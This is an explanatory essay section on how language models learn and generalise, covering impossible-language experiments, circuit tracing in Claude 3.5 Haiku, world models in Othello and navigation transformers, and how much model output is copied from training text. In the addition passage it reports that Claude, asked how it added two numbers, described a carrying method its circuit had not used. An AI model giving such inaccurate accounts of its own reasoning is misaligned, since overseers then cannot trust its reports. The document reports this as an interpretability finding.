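Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with larger models. The table gives some of their results, with "The keys to the cabinet are on the kitchen table" as the example. The percentages show how much higher the perplexity was than for matching English text:

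| Change | Example | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | kitchen are The the to table keys on cabinet the | +84% | +92% |
| Same shuffle for all sentences of equal length | on The table cabinet keys the the are to kitchen | +58% | +37% |
| Every other word first, then the rest | The to cabinet on kitchen keys the are the table | +30% | +15% |
| Verb marker four words late | The keys to the cabinet be on the kitchen table (plural) | +33% | +13% |
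| Full reversal | table kitchen the on are cabinet the to keys The | +1% | −1% |

Most of the gaps are smaller for the larger model, and Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages. But Llama had learned ordinary English before they fine-tuned it on the altered text. It could therefore succeed by working out how each version differed from English, which is much easier than learning the language from scratch. The gap didn't shrink for the random shuffle, the one change that no rule can undo. These results show how adaptable a trained model is but provide little evidence about the biases it started with.

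Studies of other languages have produced different results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (*Anything Goes?*, 2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that it nearly always learned the real language better than its scrambled versions. The exception was Italian with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped, which it learned about as well as normal Italian. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were also harder for GPT-2 to learn than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three.

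In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons between real and altered languages, covering nine languages. Models learned the real language better in 28 of them, about what chance would produce. Some of their alterations were milder, such as swapping the first and third words of a sentence. They also divided the text into tokens differently and used other training settings, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the languages themselves.

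Training length can also matter. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 ended with more than twice the loss on reversed English, but it had trained for fewer than 200 steps.

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, avoided many of these complications by inventing languages with only six symbols. They interleaved several independent sequences so that the last few symbols, up to eight, gave no information about the next one, and the nearest useful symbol came just before them. GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on every language, but it generally took longer to learn when the next symbol depended on symbols further back. Its bias toward nearby symbols slowed its learning but did not prevent it from learning these languages.

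In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Jeff Mitchell extend the objection about shuffled words to all the languages that are hard for models to learn. They call these languages "simply more complex (or random)". Futrell and Mahowald reply that learning only possible languages may be too strict a test for a model of human learning, since people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

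Bowers and Mitchell's point helps explain why learned patterns carry over to new sentences. A learner that has more trouble with complex and random languages has a bias towards simpler patterns. The mixed results for milder changes suggest that this bias is fairly general and not closely fitted to human grammar.

### When the simple rule is wrong

A preference for simple rules can also lead a model to the wrong rule, because shortcuts are often simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that took evolution millions of years to solve probably relies on superficial features of the training data, and it recommends biasing learners against such solutions. In the table above, the shortest message with only 100 verbs uses the nearest noun, which is a shortcut.

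More data helps only if it contains cases where the shortcut fails, but a model doesn't always need such cases. The models that Ahuja and colleagues trained learned to match the verb to the subject without any. Futrell and Mahowald connect such results with learning from indirect evidence. Much else in English depends on phrases, so a model that already keeps track of them needs few extra bits to encode a rule about subjects. That rule looks more complicated than the shortcut on its own, but it may be simpler for such a model to add.

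This dependence on what the learner already has brings back Goodman's problem. For someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", the rule that all emeralds are grue is shorter than the rule that they are all green, and more data can't settle which language to use. The bound on errors can't settle it either, because it applies only to new cases from the same source as the old ones.

In a neural network, the design and starting weights play the role that language plays in Goodman's account, making some functions easy to reach and others hard. Mingard, Goldblum and their colleagues explain that this has worked so far because the networks favour simple functions and the data people care about has been simple enough for that preference to help. Their explanation can't guarantee that the same will be true of the next case.

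Language models also benefit from the long record of use to which Goodman attributed our trust in "green", because the people who used the word also wrote the training text. In that text, "green" describes leaves, traffic lights and emeralds, while "grue" hardly appears outside philosophy. A model trained on this text learns to expect a green emerald in 2037, for much the same reason that we do.

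## What happens inside a model when associations compete?

A trained model has usually learned several connections that affect the next word, and they often make different words more likely. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "keys" makes "are" more likely and "cabinet" makes "is" more likely. Training doesn't erase the connection between "cabinet" and "is", because it gives the right verb in most other sentences. The model combines the competing connections each time it computes probabilities for the next word, largely by adding their effects together.

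### How a distant word can win

Each attention step and each small network adds its output to the vector already at that position, so the final vector is a sum of many contributions. To get a token's score, the network multiplies this vector number by number with a stored vector for the token and adds up the products. If we ignore a rescaling step, each contribution therefore adds to or subtracts from each token's score.

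Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in the internal vectors that stands for something, such as "the subject is plural". The further a vector points in that direction, the more active the feature is. An active feature adds to the scores of some tokens and subtracts from the scores of others. With invented numbers, three features might affect the two verbs like this:

| Feature | Effect on "is" | Effect on "are" |
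|---|---|---|
| A verb comes next | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| The last noun is singular | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| The subject is plural | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| Total score | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With only the first two features, "is" would score 2.5 higher than "are", so softmax would make it about 12 times as probable. Adding the third feature instead makes "are" about seven times as probable as "is".

That feature depends on "keys", three words before "cabinet", and attention carries the information from one position to the other. If training has shaped attention to match verbs with their subjects, "keys" might get a weight of 0.9 and "cabinet" 0.05. The weighted sum itself does not reduce the contribution of distant words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) cites several studies that located neurons and features involved in subject-verb agreement in real models.

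### Tracing a circuit

Features are hard to find because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) dealt with this by training a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The substitute reproduces the output of the model's small networks using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the next token. A set of features connected in this way is called a circuit.

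The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the original model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a smaller model, in which the substitute's top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of prompts that excluded easy ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the two models could still reach the same output by different steps. They therefore check a graph by turning features up or down in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

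### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". "Dallas" has plenty of associations that would be wrong here, from oil to the Cowboys, and "capital" fits every capital city in the world. The model might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence, or it might work out the state first. The graph contained these steps:

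1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
3. These and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. Turning down the features that promote capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they turned down the Texas features and turned up the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

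A model that had only memorized the sentence would not have changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, the capital of California. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The two routes normally lead to the same answer. When they conflicted in the California experiment, the model's answer followed the route through the state, but only because the researchers had altered that route.

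The two-step route doesn't always work. A group led by Mor Geva tested prompts such as one asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". According to *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM, models readily identified the singer as Stevie Wonder, but sometimes in a layer too late for the second step, finding his mother.

Many of the steps don't depend on particular words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions of the question. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. Counts of which words follow which could not produce this, because the three versions share hardly any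 words.

Some features lower a token's score. One becomes active when "Austin" is likely to come next and makes it less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Other features are active by default, but stronger evidence can switch them off. Some of these lead the model to decline questions about unfamiliar names.

The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning examples of what the model does on certain prompts, not evidence of how often it does it. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so for "The keys to the cabinet", it could show that information about a plural subject came from "keys", but not why attention favoured "keys" over "cabinet".

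Others have since applied the method to models anyone can download, using software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits for two-step questions in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 look similar to those in the much larger Claude. Labelling the features by hand takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful results from having a language model do it, so far on 15 reference graphs and a simple set of questions about capitals.

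### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A poet who starts a line without knowing how it will end may find that no rhyming word fits. A model that writes one token at a time could often have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues, who expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose its rhymes at the last moment, gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

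These features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which leads to a comparison with an animal. With those features turned down, the model wrote a line with a different structure, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". In another test, the researchers turned down the features for both rhyming words and turned up those for "green". They tried this at different tokens, and it changed the last word only at the line break.

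They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green," which makes sense but no longer rhymes. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute may have missed some, or the model may not always select a word in advance.

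Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments exactly, because the model and the substitute are private. Several groups ran similar experiments on open models in 2026. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal vectors over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the vector of a single token at the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. The earlier words in that line changed too. Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the added vector, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when pushed towards "-ight".

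An intervention at the end of the first line could change the rhyme even if the model hasn't chosen a word by the line break, because the model could refer back to the first rhyme word when it needs to. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the rhyme word and the line break separately by replacing the vector at one of them with a vector from a poem with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the vector at the rhyme word changed the rhyme, but replacing it at the line break hardly ever did. Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break, where the replacement produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time.

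Ma and Rui also traced how the information reaches the line break in Gemma. They picked out the attention heads (the parallel comparisons within an attention step) that gave the rhyme word the most weight. Three of them gave it 95% to 99% of their weight. Replacing the output of these three had almost no effect, but replacing the output of the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In this case, a few comparisons retrieved one earlier word, which then governed a choice about eight tokens later.

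In the large Qwen and Llama models, Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, but changing that vector had almost no effect. A network can therefore contain information it doesn't use, which is a good reason to trust interventions more than readings.

Small models seem not to use the line break at all. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced the whole vector at the line break in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, which changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin thinks this limits how widely the Claude result applies but doesn't refute it.

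Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text before it so that the word fits. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, they could change the rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed as well. But these words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The circuits they found suggest that the model writes most of the line without settling on a rhyme, and that features for "close to the end of a line" then direct attention back to the first rhyme. So there is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyming word before writing the line in some poems, but not every model rhymes this way.

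The same models do better over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because "accountant" follows. "A" is much more common than "an", and the two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Before it wrote the article, features for "accountant" were active, and they in turn activated features that promote "an".

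When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the coming noun, the models did worse on "an" but barely changed on "a". When they multiplied those features by five in cases a model had got wrong, it did much better on "an". So the models predict the more common "a" unless something specific, such as the coming noun, favors "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because there are easier ways to reduce the loss. Pretraining also barely penalizes a failure to plan, since the text supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict "accountant".

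### Adding with rough rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two sets of features at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, together the two sets favour the right answer without a separate step to carry the 1.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, although its circuit had used a different method.

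The feature for 6 and 9 also works outside sums. It was active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which shows that the model was using the feature to work out the date.

Context can also keep a model from giving the answer a feature usually promotes. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 directly promote "9", which would be right if the problem ended there. But features that respond to the remaining multiplication help activate a route that uses 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answers 27.

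In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in other language models and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it, without any single procedure for addition. The right answer usually gets the most support because it fits the most patterns. Each heuristic is quite crude. For example, one neuron, which they classed partly as promoting results from 4 to 6, has "5", "005" and "05" at the top of its list of promoted answers, but "948" and "891" are just below.

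This is the strongest evidence here for something like the pattern-matching objection. But the patterns are properties of numbers, such as their size or last digit, not frequencies of word sequences. A collection of rules can also be exact, since a table covering all 100 pairs of final digits always gives the correct last digit of a sum. Lindsey and colleagues also mention later work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models add partly by rotating numbers represented on a helix, much like the small network that learned to add on a clock. A model can evidently use both a general method and a collection of rough rules for the same problem.

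### A board inside the network

Following a story or a game, unlike doing a sum, requires keeping track of a situation as it changes. The classic test of whether a network trained on sequences does this used the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and the network learned to predict the next one. It received no description of the board or the rules.

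In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a row of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc, and a disc may have changed colour several times since a player put it down. The list of moves doesn't record these changes.

In games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

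They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal vectors. At the best layer, it misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained Othello-GPT. A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums, misclassified at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that the simpler kind works well when it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white.

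A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also altered the internal vectors until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, whereas the original predictions would have contained 2.68. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered boards, so the network could not have learned their moves from examples. The average for these boards was 0.06 errors.

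Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the board-layout test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout with up to 99% accuracy. These experiments show that predicting the next token can lead a network to track a situation that the tokens never describe. But the Othello board is small, its rules have no exceptions, and 20 million random games cover many different positions.

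### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea with the streets of Manhattan. They trained transformers on routes between pairs of intersections, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks. Given new pairs, the models all produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could read the current intersection from the models' internal vectors over 90% of the time.

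Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of an accurate map. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether the models treated two different routes to the same intersection alike. If the destination is also the same, exactly the same continuations are possible. A perfect model would score 1 on this test. They also replaced some of the turns the models chose with other legal turns, picked at random, and counted how many routes still reached the destination validly:

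| Training routes | Score for routes to the same place | Valid with no turns replaced | With 1% replaced | With 10% replaced | With 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The drop to 69% understates the effect of a detour, because most trips in that test had none. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with 1% of turns replaced, only about a third of trips would contain an unexpected turn. Roughly a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

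The random-walk model is harder to interpret. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. Adding errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much better map, so occasional slips can't explain the result. Yet this model coped very well with detours. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), detours made all the navigation models fail, but this one failed only when detours were much more frequent. Even when three-quarters of its turns were replaced, 74% of its routes were valid.

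Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as they changed its moves. Championship players avoid bad moves, and shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so unlike random data, both kinds of data teach a network little about what to do after a mistake.

The number of layers also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a transformer for the same taxi task with 48 layers instead of 12 but about the same number of parameters. The extra layers helped a great deal, while longer vectors hardly helped. This makes sense if following a position through many turns takes more successive steps than a shallow network can perform.

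In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then trained it further on a few examples of the forces between the bodies. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have needed little help to predict other forces correctly, but this one extended the examples in ways that did not follow the law, as though it had learned separate rules for separate cases. Models that did better on such tests also more easily learned new tasks that depend on the same laws.

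### What happens when the situation changes?

A model of the world and a large set of local rules can give the same predictions in ordinary cases, so telling them apart requires an unusual case. Suppose a driver following a network's directions is forced to turn left. If the network tracks the car's position on an accurate map, it only needs to update the position and find a new route. If it relies on rules about which turns usually come next on the way to a destination, the forced turn may produce a combination of cues that no rule covers, and the directions will become useless.

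The taxi models trained on shortest routes failed in this way. Othello-GPT behaved more like a system with a model of the world, since it adjusted its predictions correctly even to impossible boards. Both are transformers trained to predict the next token, so neither result holds for all such training. The taxi model trained on random walks falls between the two, because its map was poor but still good enough for most detours.

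The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a similar middle position. He told Communications of the ACM that language models form "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", and that these operate alongside shallower rules. Claude's answer about Dallas fits this description, since it came from both a route through Texas and a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If Levinstein is right, a model should handle a changed situation well when the more general route outweighs the shortcuts, and otherwise give the familiar answer.

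A short story could test this. Suppose it begins by saying that Dallas now belongs to California, and a few pages later a character asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The right answer in the story is Sacramento. To answer correctly, a model has to carry the changed fact forward from the first page, use California in place of Texas, and add more to the score of "Sacramento" than the old connection between Dallas and Austin adds to the score of "Austin".

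## How much of the output is copied from the training text?

Claim (a) is that a model's output consists of pieces of its training text. A story in which Dallas belongs to California could be new as a whole and still consist of sentences copied from that text. Researchers can test the claim without looking inside the model, by searching the training text for strings from the output. Most companies keep their training text private, so the most exact results come from smaller, open models.

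### Counting new n-grams

The usual measure is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the training text. The three sentences about Sam and the green eggs are few enough to work through by hand. The bigram model built from them could write "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" and "I am Sam I am Sam":

| Length of run | New runs in "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" | New runs in "I am Sam I am Sam" |
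|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 words | 1 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 words | 1 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

A bigram model only produces word pairs that it has counted, so none of the pairs are new. The only new three-word run in the longer sentence is "Sam I do", where the model switched from one source sentence to another. Every four-word run in "I am Sam I am Sam" is new, so it scores as far more original than the longer sentence when measured by four-word runs, although it is a much worse sentence.

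The score also depends heavily on the length of the runs. In almost any new text, most word pairs have appeared before, but runs of 100 words hardly ever recur unless someone copied them. Testing whether a model copies more than a human writer would therefore requires comparing its text with new human writing, using runs of the same length.

### Models compared with people

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues had GPT-2 and three smaller networks continue 1,000 texts each, and compared the results with the original human continuations. In the output of the smaller networks, which were trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, meaning absent from the training text, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs of more than six words, a larger share was new in the networks' text than in the human text. About 74%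 of one network's sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence, compared with 76% of the human sentences, so the network was not just putting new words into old sentence patterns.

GPT-2 also made up words, such as "IKEA-ness". In one sentence, it used the new word "FOIA-requesters" as the subject and correctly gave it the plural verb "are", although three singular nouns came in between. It could not have copied that agreement from a sentence about FOIA-requesters, because the word did not appear in its training text. GPT-2 was less reliable on meaning. For example, it described "a 1,240-lb (735-kg) device", although 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms.

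Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the comparison with Pythia-12B, an open model, and searched all 334 billion tokens of its training text. For human writing, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after that text was collected:

| Length of run | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
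| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia produced new pairs slightly more often than people did and new long runs less often, the reverse of the earlier result. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpora may explain this, but the methods also differed. McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only among the 40 most likely tokens, which makes text less novel. They also took their human text from the same collection as the training text, and such collections often contain duplicates. When Merrill and colleagues checked text that Pythia's developers had held back from training, a quarter of the documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text. If they had used that text as the human baseline, Pythia would have looked more original than people.

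Larger models copied more. For each token, the longest run ending there that also appeared in the training text averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for text written by people. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 had a bigger effect, reducing the share of ten-token runs that were new from 93% to 71%. Pythia's loss on the last token of a run longer than ten tokens was about half as large if the run had appeared in the training text. The most likely token is therefore often one that completes a run from that text, and a low temperature makes it even more likely to be chosen.

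### What models copy word for word

Most of the longest copied passages appear many times in the training text. Pythia wrote 64 tokens of a standard software licence that appear 45,000 times in its training text. GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of over 1,000 words. All three Wikipedia networks produced the same 100-word passage about the Boat Race, a yearly rowing contest, because the articles on different years repeat it 56 times. A good writer would do some of this copying too, since the right way to continue a standard licence is with the rest of its text.

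A model is much less likely to reproduce a passage in full if the passage occurs only a few times in the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a test in which the model was given the first half of each of 965 documents from its training text and seldom reproduced the second half. One exception was an Estonian medical text that appeared five times in the training data, and also in translation. In a similar test on Portuguese web pages, described in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), over 99% of the continuations matched the original for at most six words in a row. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition also influences which passages a model memorizes when it is trained further on new data.

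Memorization also still depends on model size. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), the smaller of two models trained on the same code memorized up to 50% less of it.

According to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), commercial models can output thousands of words of a famous novel almost exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats such memorization as a limit of Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG, because the model's compression preserves some passages very accurately.

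In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied how much text chat models reproduce in ordinary use, rather than how much they can reproduce. They gave the models everyday requests, such as for a travel blog or a tutorial, and looked for strings of at least 50 characters that also occurred in 10 terabytes of web text. These strings made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The share was at least three times as high in explanatory writing as in creative writing, and it was highest in encyclopedia articles, at over 27%. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

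Many of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two people could easily write independently. But stock phrases don't explain all of the overlap, which was almost twice as high in the models' news articles about events that their training text could have covered as in those about later events. The models' stories and explanations also overlapped with the web more than people's did on the same tasks. In film reviews, some people copied more than the models did. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 human reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, and found that 122 were copies of other reviews.

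In the available tests, newer models copied few long runs of words. *StoryScope* (2026) compared over 50,000 stories by models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the human stories their prompts were based on. Between 0.4% and 1.2% of each model's stories shared a suspicious 13-word run with the human story. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that research papers GPT models wrote from a real paper's title and abstract shared almost no 13-word runs with the rest of that paper, apart from things like the titles of cited works. Both tests compared each output only with its matching human document, so they would have missed anything the models copied from elsewhere.

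### New wording that doesn't fit

A low rate of copying doesn't show that a model writes well, because a program that picked words at random would hardly ever copy a long run of words either. McCoy and colleagues found that every change to the sampling settings that made text more novel also made it worse. They counted text as worse if another model assigned it a lower probability.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, instead paid 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely and judge individual expressions, and collected 8,618 ratings. Half of the passages in the main study came from stories in the *New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest from summaries of those stories. The writers marked whether each expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context and whether it seemed novel. An expression counted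 as creative if it passed all three tests.

The researchers measured n-gram novelty by how improbable each expression was under Liu and colleagues' longest-match method. Expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative in about 91% of their ratings. Creative expressions were rare at every level of novelty, but the odds that an expression was judged creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. New wording is therefore very weak evidence of creativity. Familiar wording can also be creative. The writers admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which scored very low for n-gram novelty.

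In the open models' text, more novel wording was less likely to fit its context, an effect that was absent in the human text. Among expressions that made sense on their own, each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty lowered the odds of a good fit by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. At an average level of novelty, OLMo-2's expressions were slightly more likely to fit than the human ones, so the problem was specific to unusual wording. One possible reason is that a person usually chooses an odd phrase for a purpose, while a model may produce one because sampling happened to pick an unlikely token.

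Saakyan and colleagues also ran a small exploratory study of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, then among the strongest models, with five passages from each. The odds that a writer would judge one of the models' expressions creative were about half those for the human text. For a typical writer and passage, this means about 2% of expressions instead of 4%. The human text came from the *New Yorker*, which most human writing would not match either. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored very high for n-gram novelty but was not judged creative. For both models, more novel wording again tended to fit less well, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers also lacked the models' training text, so they could only estimate which wording was new to them. These results date from 2025, and both companies have since released newer models.

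A model can become more original without getting worse. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave each text a score for its share of new n-grams and another for quality, as judged by GPT-4o. They combined the two with the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

The combined score is low if either originality or quality is low, so a perfect copy and original gibberish both score poorly. Raising the temperature of OLMo-7B made its text more original, but beyond a certain point quality fell so much that the combined score fell too. Post-training improved both originality and quality. In lines of poetry, the share of new 5-grams rose from 41% in the base model to 71% in the post-trained one, and quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62. The human lines had 36% new 5-grams and a quality of 0.63. On problems that required using household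 objects in unusual ways, the post-trained model was still well behind people on quality.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found less copying after post-training. In scientific abstracts, the longest run of words that matched a large corpus fell from an average of 8.8 words to 6.3. So post-trained assistants probably copy less from their training text than results from Pythia-12B, a base model, suggest.

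### New wording, old content

N-gram novelty also misses paraphrase. If someone changed every tenth word of a copied article, nearly all of its ten-word runs would be new, but the article would mean much the same thing. Chiang raised the same concern about paraphrasing.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, tried to measure whether the content was new. They used a program that gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, and searched the full training text of two families of small models for the passages closest to each output. They then divided the output's similarity to those passages by the same measure for human writing that was not in the training text. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the training text as new human writing usually is, and a higher score means it is closer.

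When the models had 1,000 tokens of a document to continue, the older model family scored about 1 and the newer one slightly higher. Without a prompt, both stayed closer to their training text. Solutions to school mathematics problems were also close to the training text, as expected, because there are few ways to write out a correct solution. Within the newer family, the smaller model's output was more novel than the larger one's.

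Post-training generally increased novelty here too, but that isn't always an improvement, as one of the paper's examples shows. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The post-trained model gave a more novel answer, which scored 0.51 and began by warning of a blockage in the digestive system. Davydov and colleagues counted both answers as correct, but the second was more misleading, since the reference answer was that gum passes through, and blockages are rare.

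The largest of these models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current assistants. *GENIE* (2026) tests many larger models and measures novelty in features such as plot and setting, but it compares their stories with stories by other models. It can therefore show that models write similar stories, but not that they took them from the training text. The researchers had to remove incoherent stories first, because these would have scored as highly novel.

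### How long are the pieces?

The counts for Pythia-12B limit the average length of any copied pieces. Suppose all of Pythia's output consisted of copied pieces of 20 tokens. A ten-token run could start at any of the first 11 tokens of a piece and lie entirely inside it, so at least 55% of the ten-token runs would appear in the training text. Only 7% did. For pieces that average L tokens, the share is at least (L − 9)/L, which is 7% or less only if L is below about 9.7. So if Pythia's output consists entirely of copied pieces, their average length is under ten tokens, or about seven words.

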